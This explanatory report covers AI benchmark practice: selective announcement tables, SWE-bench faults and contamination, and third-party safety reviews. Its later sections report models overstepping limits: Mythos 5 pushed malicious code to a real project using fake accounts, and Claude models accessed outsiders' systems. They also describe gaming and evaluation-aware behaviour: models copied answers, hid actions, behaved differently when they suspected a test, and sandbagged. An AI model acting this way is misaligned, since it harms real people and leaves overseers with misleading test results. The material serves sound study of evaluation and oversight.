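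The model also predicts that private organisations will spend too little on good tests, because whoever pays for a test bears the whole cost, while every buyer, developer and government that relies on the scores shares the benefit. FrontierMath fits this prediction, since the company that paid for it had its own reasons to want a hard mathematics test and got access to most of the problems. But the model is theoretical and can't show how fast costs will rise.

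Benchmark designers can work around the shortage of question-writers by using unsolved problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 problems from a list of 652 unsolved ones associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so the test needs no answer key. With a budget of $300 per problem, testing one model costs at most about $20,000.

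GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3 per cent, and the other four systems solved none. The test can't yet separate those four because it is too hard for them, the opposite of saturation. It will also lose questions as models solve them, because later models can learn published proofs from their training data.

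## Model announcements and the people who read the scores

Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI choose the tests in their own indices, but many people first see a new model's scores in its developer's announcement. The developer decides which benchmarks to include and often runs them itself.

### What eleven developers showed in 2025

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, studied 139 model releases from 2025 by 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They recorded every benchmark mentioned in the press releases and blog posts, 231 in all.

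The developers' choices overlapped little. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2 per cent) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5 per cent) in only one release. The most common was AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition for school pupils, which appeared in 46.8 per cent of announcements. The chance that two announcements picked at random both include it is about 22 per cent.

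Comparing models is easier for a typical buyer than these percentages suggest. They are percentages of benchmarks, so a long list of rarely used benchmarks raises them even if developers have a few in common. The sample also includes models that produce images, sound or video, and nobody would give a speech model and a coding model the same tests. About three-quarters of announcements included a score on at least one of five well-known tests of general knowledge, such as MMLU or GPQA, though two developers might pick different ones.

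Developers also described the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench's makers present it as a test of programming, but only 53.7 per cent of the announcements that used it described it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Some of these differences are harmless, since programming takes reasoning. But a reader who compares two companies' "reasoning" scores may be comparing a programming test with a mathematics test.

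Baack and colleagues also looked up who had written the benchmarks and found that 43.9 per cent of authors worked in industry and 39.0 per cent in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the shares were 49.3 and 33.0 per cent. Developers had wholly or partly made 36 of the benchmarks they used to test their own models, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own.

The study covers one year of announcements, so it can't show whether developers' habits were changing. Comparing old benchmarks with new ones doesn't solve this, because the data include only old benchmarks that developers still used in 2025, and university benchmarks may stay in use for more or less time than company ones. One researcher categorized the benchmarks, though the others reviewed the results. The study also lists SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, as the most widely adopted benchmark published in 2025, but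 OpenAI released it in August 2024, according to the company's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

### One row in the GPT-6 Astra announcement

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, calling it the smartest model in the world. The announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, and compares Astra with older OpenAI models and with Anthropic's Claude models. One comparison uses AutomationBench, a test of routine work in business software, which Anthropic had also used when it announced Claude Fable 5.1. Vellum, which sells tools for building AI applications, reproduced figures from both announcements.

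| Model | OpenAI's table (%) | Anthropic's table (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.4 | not included |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.4 | 31.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.1 | 19.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17.4 | 17.1 |

The scores for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 match to the decimal in Anthropic's and OpenAI's tables, so OpenAI probably copied them or both companies used the same source. The scores for the two weakest models differ between the tables, which means they come from different runs or different ways of scoring. The differences don't look like favouritism, since OpenAI's model scores higher in Anthropic's table than in OpenAI's own.

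Vellum notes that Anthropic gave Fable 5 a zero wherever its safeguards blocked a request as risky. That is the right rule for customers who will meet the same safeguards, but it understates what the model can do. Part of the rise in scores from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 may therefore come from safeguards that blocked fewer requests.

Giving models tools can also change how they compare. On another test in Anthropic's announcement, Fable 5.1 scored 3 points higher than two earlier Claude models when none of them had tools. With tools, all three scored within 1.4 points of each other.

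Developers can also choose how long a model reasons before it answers. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, an independent test at the model's "max" setting, each task took 19.2 minutes and cost $6.24 on average. More reasoning does not always help. A correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 states that the model did best on a test called Vending-Bench at "high effort", not at "max effort" as first written. A company that tries several settings and reports the best one for each test will get higher scores than one that uses the same setting throughout.

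The AutomationBench row, as Vellum reproduces it, has a single percentage for each model, without the reasoning setting or the number of attempts. If a model has a chance p of completing a task on each independent attempt, its chance of completing it at least once in k attempts is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 0.18 chance of solving a task on each attempt, roughly GPT-5.6 Sol's score, would have a 45 per cent chance (1 − 0.82³) of solving it at least once in three independent attempts, which is more than Astra's 41.4 per cent. Real models gain less from extra attempts because they tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. Nothing suggests that OpenAI gave Astra more attempts than the others, but readers can't rule it out without knowing how many attempts each model had.

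Astra's 10-point lead over Fable 5.1 is much larger than the discrepancies between the two tables, so it is fairly good evidence that Astra is better at this test. The evidence is weaker for BenchCAD, in which models reconstruct engineering designs from pictures. Astra scored 95.9 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 84.3, but OpenAI notes that it used modified settings for the Claude runs.

### What independent reruns add

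In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, measured how much such conditions matter. The test, from the data company Scale AI, has 731 public tasks. In each one, a model must change existing software so that it passes tests the model can't see. The model needs a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and read the results. Developers often use their own scaffolds. CAIS ran every model in the same simple scaffold, Terminus-2, and also ran OpenAI's models in OpenAI's own, Codex. The table gives success rates in per cent.

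| Model | Developer's figure | CAIS with Terminus-2 | CAIS with Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7 | 50.5 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4 | 38.3 | 50.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4 | 56.7 | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6 | 51.4 | not given |

GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points in the developers' figures, but Opus 4.6 leads by 6.2 points with Terminus-2. The standard error of each gap is about 2.6 points, so chance could explain GPT-5.4's lead but probably not Opus 4.6's.

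Which ranking is more useful depends on how the reader plans to use the models. The Codex result is more relevant to a programmer who plans to use GPT-5.4 in Codex. Running every model in the same scaffold makes the scores comparable for one way of using the models, but it may disadvantage a model whose developer trained it to work with other tools.

Independent testers also make choices. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the organisation runs 484 of that test's 500 tasks because the others don't work reliably on its computers. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Leaving out 16 tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and in Epoch AI's example with GPT-5 mini it changed the score by 0.1. Upgrading the scaffold in February 2026 had a larger effect, raising scores significantly.

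Outsiders sometimes can't rerun a test properly. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The model refused some of their prompts and passed others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, this happened every time.

### Whether announcement tables are stories

Baack and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks in announcements are now "narrative devices", which companies use to tell a story of progress that helps them in the market. The changing labels and in-house tests fit this view, as does the setting in which companies publish scores. OpenAI's Astra announcement, for example, includes praise from customers, including a legal software firm's remark that the model works like "a discerning lawyer".

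But the researchers inferred this claim about companies' purposes from published choices, without interviewing the people who made them or seeing the results that companies left out. Some of the evidence has a more ordinary explanation. Developers need new tests when old ones are saturated, and may write their own if nobody has yet tested the kind of work a new product does. Baack and colleagues point out that over 60 per cent of mentions of Humanity's Last Exam came after FutureHouse reported errors in the test's answers in July 2025. But the test had appeared only that January, and developers usually take time to adopt a new one.

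CAIS's reruns suggest that the published scores are roughly accurate. Its result for GPT-5.4 with Codex was 3 points below OpenAI's, and its result for Claude Opus 4.6 was 3 points above Anthropic's.

A company can still mislead readers with accurate numbers by leaving out the tests on which its model did badly, much as developers could publish only their best private result from Chatbot Arena. An outsider can correct this by giving every model the same list of tests, but not by rerunning only the tests the company published. Astra came behind three Claude models on Artificial Analysis's index, according to Vellum, though it led Epoch AI's index.

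### How OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

Academic researchers created SWE-bench in 2023 from problems that programmers had reported and fixed in 12 open-source projects. A model gets the report and the software as it was before the fix. Its solution counts only if it passes the project's own tests, which the model doesn't see. Some of these tests were unfair, so OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500, which it released in 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. Most leading AI developers then reported scores on it.

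By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company asked whether the models or the test were responsible. It took the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent:

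- In 35.5 per cent, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution. One test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for extra features that the description had not asked for.
- The other 5.1 per cent had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI also found contamination. It used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Given only a problem's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce much of the description and the human programmer's fix, including the line numbers.

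The 59.4 per cent applies only to problems that o3 had trouble with, and amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the whole test. OpenAI called these problems "extremely difficult or impossible" to solve as written. A model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6 per cent. In June 2026 Anthropic reported 95.5 per cent for Claude Fable 5, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). If that run used all 500 problems, Fable 5 failed only 22 or 23 and must have passed at least 59 of the 82. It may have remembered the fixes or guessed the missing requirements from the surrounding code, or OpenAI's reviewers may have been too pessimistic, but we can't tell which from the score alone.

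In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and asked other developers to do the same. It had no authority to end the test for everyone. Anthropic kept reporting scores, and Epoch AI kept running the test but labelled it "Flawed". OpenAI had put together the 500 problems, used them to advertise its own models, and competed with the companies it was asking to stop. Because the problems were public, anyone could check OpenAI's examples without trusting its motives.

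OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but it stopped being useful even sooner. The best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, a date given in The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, while software engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space while the hidden test required two.

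This time OpenAI did not name a successor. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June, after finding that some models copied the answer from a project's stored history. It switched to DeepSWE, a test from the company Datacurve. The Decoder reports that the switch raised GPT-5.5, running in Codex, from 65 to 76 points and put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73. GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. It may have scored lower because it did not copy answers while some rivals did, or because it was bad at these particular tasks.

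### Expecting scores to keep rising

OpenAI's response to the slowdown fits an argument that the social scientist Alexander Campolo makes in *State-of-the-Art* (2025). He suggests that benchmarks settle disputes by giving everyone a ranking, and that steady small improvements then make the whole exercise seem legitimate. When a test is saturated, researchers write a harder one and scores start to rise again. People come to expect this pattern to continue. Campolo calls this outlook "presentist" because researchers measure progress against the current best system rather than a final goal.

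OpenAI was right to check SWE-bench Verified when scores stopped rising quickly, because the test had real faults. But companies that examine a benchmark only when scores stall will mostly find errors that hold scores down. OpenAI's first audit covered only problems that its model had trouble with, so it could not have found tests that were too easy to pass. The July audit looked for these too, and the engineers named incomplete tests as the most common fault in 9.4 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks.

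Campolo offers his ideas as hypotheses and did not measure anyone's expectations. Progress on benchmarks is also less steady than he suggests. On FrontierMath Tier 4, for example, most of the gain came shortly before the test was saturated. Researchers could test his idea by showing some forecasters a graph of past scores, giving others only descriptions of what models can do, and comparing their predictions.

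### Eight researchers and their leaderboards

There is little direct evidence about how people use the scores they read. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) draws on interviews with eight computer scientists recruited through the University of Waterloo in Canada and through personal contacts. Five were doctoral students, one was a master's student and two were postdoctoral researchers. Three worked on language processing and the other five in fields such as privacy and the design of software for people.

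Seven of the eight relied mainly on colleagues' recommendations to choose a language model. All eight preferred rankings based on human votes over fixed benchmarks, partly because they found votes easier to understand. "I do not understand what it means if MMLU is 68% or 72%," one said. Seven wanted leaderboards to show what each model costs.

Sadeghi and colleagues describe a paradox in which all eight interviewees distrusted leaderboards but kept using them as rough guides. Their own counts only partly support this. Five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and one had never checked a ranking. In the paper's summary of themes, six people both distrusted and used leaderboards, and only three used them to narrow down their options. The interviewers also showed everyone examples of leaderboards, so some people may have formed their opinions during the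 interview.

Those who did use rankings weren't really contradicting themselves. Someone choosing among 200 models can use a rough ranking to pick five, then try them on her own work. A mistake in the ranking does her little harm, because she makes the final choice herself. These people also don't fit Donald MacKenzie's certainty trough, which predicts the most confidence among people who rely on tests that others made, but eight interviews are weak evidence against it.

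Scores can also matter to researchers who don't trust them. All three language researchers said reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the top-scoring models. Those who worked on privacy or software design reported no such pressure. One researcher said reviewers had asked why a study did not use a larger model, which the university's computers could not have run.

### Who gains when a few organisations set the tests

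The philosopher Jason Branford and the computer scientist Angelie Kraft see that kind of pressure as part of a wider injustice. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, apply four of the forms of oppression described by the political philosopher Iris Marion Young:

- **Exploitation:** researchers everywhere work to raise scores on public tests, but large companies are best placed to turn the improvements into products.
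- **Marginalisation:** laboratories with little computing power get less recognition, as do people who work on languages that the popular tests leave out.
- **Powerlessness:** researchers can compete but can't change what counts as success, and the public has to take the scores on trust.
- **Cultural imperialism:** tests written mostly at Western institutions pass for a neutral standard.

They don't think most of the people involved intend harm. They call the injustice "avoidable" because powerful companies could change the system but haven't.

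Branford and Kraft argue that well-funded institutions increasingly create the most popular benchmarks, and they cite Baack and colleagues' study in support. In that study, industry's share of authors was only about 5 percentage points larger than academia's, a smaller gap than the argument might suggest. The gap was 16 points for benchmarks from 2025 but less than 1 point in Chinese developers' announcements. These figures are also based on the number of authors rather than benchmarks, so one test with hundreds of contributors outweighs dozens of small ones.

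The small overlap between announcements is also a problem for the argument. A benchmark can force researchers to compete on its terms only if many of them have to use it, and most of the 231 benchmarks appeared in only one developer's announcements. The pressure that Branford and Kraft describe is more plausible for the few tests that nearly everyone knows.

But authorship is a poor measure of power over benchmarks. University researchers created SWE-bench, yet OpenAI selected the 500 problems that became the standard version and later led the move to abandon them. A company can also leave a test out of its announcement, regardless of who wrote it. So Baack and colleagues' finding that developers choose such different tests is better evidence of the companies' power than the authorship figures.

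Outsiders can also gain from shared tests, as Simon Funk did in the Netflix contest. Branford and Kraft accept that science needs some common standards, but they also want evaluations designed for particular places and uses, with a say for the people affected. They want regulators to provide the means. Such a test would be little help to someone comparing 200 models, but it could be much more useful to a clinic that needs to know whether one model understands its patients' language.

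## Safety tests that inform company and government decisions

Companies and governments run safety tests to inform decisions that are harder to undo than a clinic's choice of model, which the clinic can change later. One such decision is whether to release a model that could help people carry out cyberattacks. In many of these tests, a low score is the reassuring result.

### How a score becomes a decision

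Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy names dangerous abilities and what the company must do once a model has them. The point at which such a rule applies is called a threshold. One threshold concerns models that could automate AI research and development (R&D), because progress might then outrun people's ability to check it. Testers usually reason like this:

1. They choose tasks that any model with the dangerous ability should be able to do.
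2. If a model fails the tasks, they conclude that it is below the threshold.
3. If it passes, they have learnt little, because a model without the dangerous ability might pass too. They need harder tasks or another kind of evidence.

Similarly, a teacher can conclude that a pupil who fails algebra isn't ready for calculus without assuming that every pupil who passes is ready.

In June 2026 METR tried to find an upper limit to the abilities of Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. METR could not set a limit without harder tasks, but it judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and make poor choices in an open-ended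 research task, and limited information from Anthropic suggested that the model was roughly in line with earlier progress.

Three months later, METR contributed to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. A system card is a developer's report on a new model's tests and safeguards. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR was less independent here than NIST had been in the speech recognition contests.

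A company can also change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists new thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. A model "below the threshold" in February may therefore have met a different standard from one below it in August.

### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the evidence

Anthropic's risk reports combine many tests and arguments into an overall judgement. In February 2026 the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed in May, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. That evidence included a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and it found that Anthropic had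 counted a missing answer as a no.

A small survey can miss a sizeable minority. Even if none of 16 randomly chosen employees thinks a model could replace a junior researcher, about one in six of all employees might think so. If 17 per cent of all employees did, the chance that a random sample of 16 would include none of them would be (1 − 0.17)^16, or about 5 per cent.

METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated research in a key field.

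Part of the 186-page August report covers misalignment, in which a model acts against what its developers and users intend. According to a cybersecurity blog's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be very good at acting undetected, that severe unnoticed misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm.

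In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

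These grounds matter because the models' abilities are changing quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 5 per cent chance that a model is severely misaligned, a 2 per cent chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe, and a 50 per cent chance that the safeguards would then fail. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 2,000. If the next model has the same chances of misalignment and safeguard failure, but a 40 per cent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the risk rises to 1 in 100.

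Jurkovic and colleagues had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have stopped them from publishing, but redacted nothing. Anthropic announced that month in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access".

METR published a much better-informed study in November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders could therefore check less of this study than of the earlier one. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Donald MacKenzie's certainty trough would predict such doubts among people so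 close to the work.

In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning threshold is set below the level at which serious harm is expected. Crossing it may cause no harm, but is supposed to prompt preparation.

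Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might escape human control, and that companies' claims about this are too imprecise to verify. If evaluators publish only a verdict, readers can't tell a careful evaluator from one that is friendly to the company. Theodore Porter described institutions that responded to distrust by adopting strict numerical rules, but Cotra says the science needed to write such rules doesn't exist yet.

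### Tests that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested models' hacking skills by asking them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' usual safeguards against hacking. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), AISI reviewed 122 runs of one challenge and found ten in which a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

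Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the figure for Mythos 5 at nine of 43 runs, or 21 per cent. The 95 per cent interval is about 9 to 33 per cent and applies only to that challenge under those conditions. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI (2026) reported no real-world harm.

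Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to outsiders' systems without permission during the company's own tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model might have been online. This search missed the fourth because it left out some transcripts of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The result is reassuring, but its reliability depends on how well Claude can recognise misconduct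 by other Claude models.

Projection, Trevor Pinch's term for the step from test to use, assumes that the two are separate, comparable situations. AISI regarded the exercise as a test because it had set the task, planned to score the result and expected the effects to stay within the exercise. Only that last condition matters to outsiders, and because it failed, the software maintainer saw an attack by strangers rather than a test.

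Like Steve Woolgar's testers at the computer company, AISI had to decide what to blame. It admitted that its own design had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour, and it also investigated the model. Anthropic judged that the models' behaviour in its four cases was misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. The false instructions explain some of the models' behaviour, but a careful agent would still have stopped on finding evidence that the instructions were false.

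*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a rerun of the exercise for AISI in a simulated copy of the original setting. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. AISI reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it often answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

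The people in the copy really were simulated, so a model that ignored the warning may have disbelieved it rather than disregarded the harm. Researchers could remove that doubt only by putting real people at risk. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The July incident supports this advice because the model there also reasoned that it was in a simulation, and it was wrong.

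### Models that recognise a test

Researchers call a model evaluation-aware if it can distinguish tests from ordinary use. The model may only have learnt from its training text that certain wording, or an unusually tidy dilemma, tends to appear in tests, so the term need not imply awareness in the human sense.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognize tests. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to come from a test. A model's score was the chance that it gave a randomly chosen test a higher probability than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Models have become much more capable since then.

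This experiment measured whether models can spot a test when asked, but not whether they behave differently as a result. Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined that in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) by altering how much a model's written reasoning treated the situation as a test. Models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding information from their users, when the reasoning mentioned a test than when it did not.

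Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of cases it takes for tests and in 11 per cent of all others, and recognises 80 per cent of tests. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is:

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11 = 3 per cent

If the model never mistakes real use for a test, its rate in use is 11 per cent. If a new version recognises 95 per cent of tests but is otherwise the same, its measured rate falls to 1.5 per cent. It looks twice as safe, although its behaviour in use has not changed. Running more tests of the same kind would not reveal this.

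In AISI's simulated exercise, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but wrote more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI differ on whether the newer models attacked less because they were better trained or because they recognized the test. Counting how often a model mentions a test can't settle this, because a model may respond to the clues without writing about them. METR (2026) had raised the same worry in March about Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's August report lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

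In the July incident the model made the opposite mistake and took real people for part of a test. A model that suspects it is being tested may change its behaviour according to what the test seems to reward. It has reason to be careful in a test of honesty, but in a hacking exercise, where the task is to attack, a model that thinks everything is simulated has less reason to hold back.

People also behave differently when they know someone is watching. In 2014, Jocelyn Srigley and colleagues reported on a hospital that had put electronic counters in its soap and hand-rub dispensers. Staff used dispensers within an auditor's sight 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 times for those out of sight. An inspector who relied on the auditor's notes would have thought staff cleaned their hands much more often than they did.

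Hospital audits and model tests pose the same problem of inference, because in both cases the tester sees an unrepresentative sample of behaviour. They differ in other ways. A nurse knows that the patients are real whether or not an auditor is present, while a model may have only text to judge by. People can also get used to being watched, while a model usually starts each run with no memory of the last. Testers have an advantage with models, because they can replay the same situation thousands of times, change one clue and compare the results, and they can examine a model's internal activity. They can also build tests from records of real use, much as the hospital used counters that staff ignored.

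### The makers of safety benchmarks

Many safety tests are ordinary benchmarks that count how often a model gives toxic, biased or dangerous answers, rather than tests for hacking or automated research. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built such benchmarks, four of them in industry. The interviewees thought that benchmarks would ideally help people compare models and hold developers to account. But they didn't use published benchmarks when they evaluated deployed systems. Those in industry relied on users' complaints, records of use and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

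The interviewees often didn't know whether anyone used their benchmarks, and only one of the five regularly updated his. He gave each dataset an expiry date because he expected models to learn any question he published. He also complained that a good or bad score had no clear consequences, except that a company could use it to say "my product is okay".

They had different views on what to do when the people who label answers disagree. One had held repeated training sessions to get mental health experts to agree on what counts as harmful, which even psychiatrists find difficult. Another thought a benchmark should record the disagreement, since a stereotype that offends people in one country may mean nothing in another. Someone has to decide whose judgement of harm a benchmark treats as correct, a problem NIST's speech tests did not have because people could check which words a speaker had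 used.

Five people recruited through the researchers' contacts and social media can't represent the field. They worked on subjects such as bias and mental health, so their views may not apply to tests of hacking.

In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's research centre reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 on the shortcomings of benchmarks. They sorted the complaints into nine groups, including poor documentation, weak construct validity, commercial incentives and gaming. They began with the paper on "general" benchmarks by Raji and colleagues and followed citations from there, keeping only work whose main subject was criticism. The review therefore catalogues the possible problems well but can't show how common they are.

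Two problems matter especially for safety decisions. The first is sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. Researchers have shown that developers can train models to do this. Sandbagging undermines the reasoning behind thresholds, because failing a task no longer shows that a model lacks the ability. The second is that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with models' general abilities, so a developer can present a more capable model as safer without having done any work on safety.

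### What official guidance and law leave to judgement

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published draft guidance in early 2026, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. The center asks evaluators to state what they want to learn, choose benchmarks that fit that purpose, record how they ran the tests and report the uncertainty in the results. Following these practices would have prevented several of the muddles over MMLU, where testers used different prompts and scoring rules. But the guidance is voluntary, and evaluators still have to decide how closely a benchmark must match its purpose and what score is good enough.

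The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, uses benchmarks in several decisions, as Eriksson and colleagues point out. One is whether a general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots, poses a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The Act puts a model in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", judged by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". It doesn't name the benchmarks or set a score, but it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations has such capabilities. Regulators can apply that number without agreeing on what a model can do, but it becomes a poorer guide to capability as developers learn to get more capable models from the same amount of computing.

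Developers of models in this class must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and must document attempts to make them misbehave. The Act sets no pass mark for these evaluations either. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks to measure it. An error rate appropriate for sorting applications may be far too high for rejecting them, and a benchmark cannot determine where the limit should be.

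The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions", which it defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Anthropic's four incidents fit neither description well, because the testers meant to run a simulation but the models acted on real companies' systems. Whether the exemption covers such a case depends on whether a court looks at what the testers intended or at where the effects occurred.
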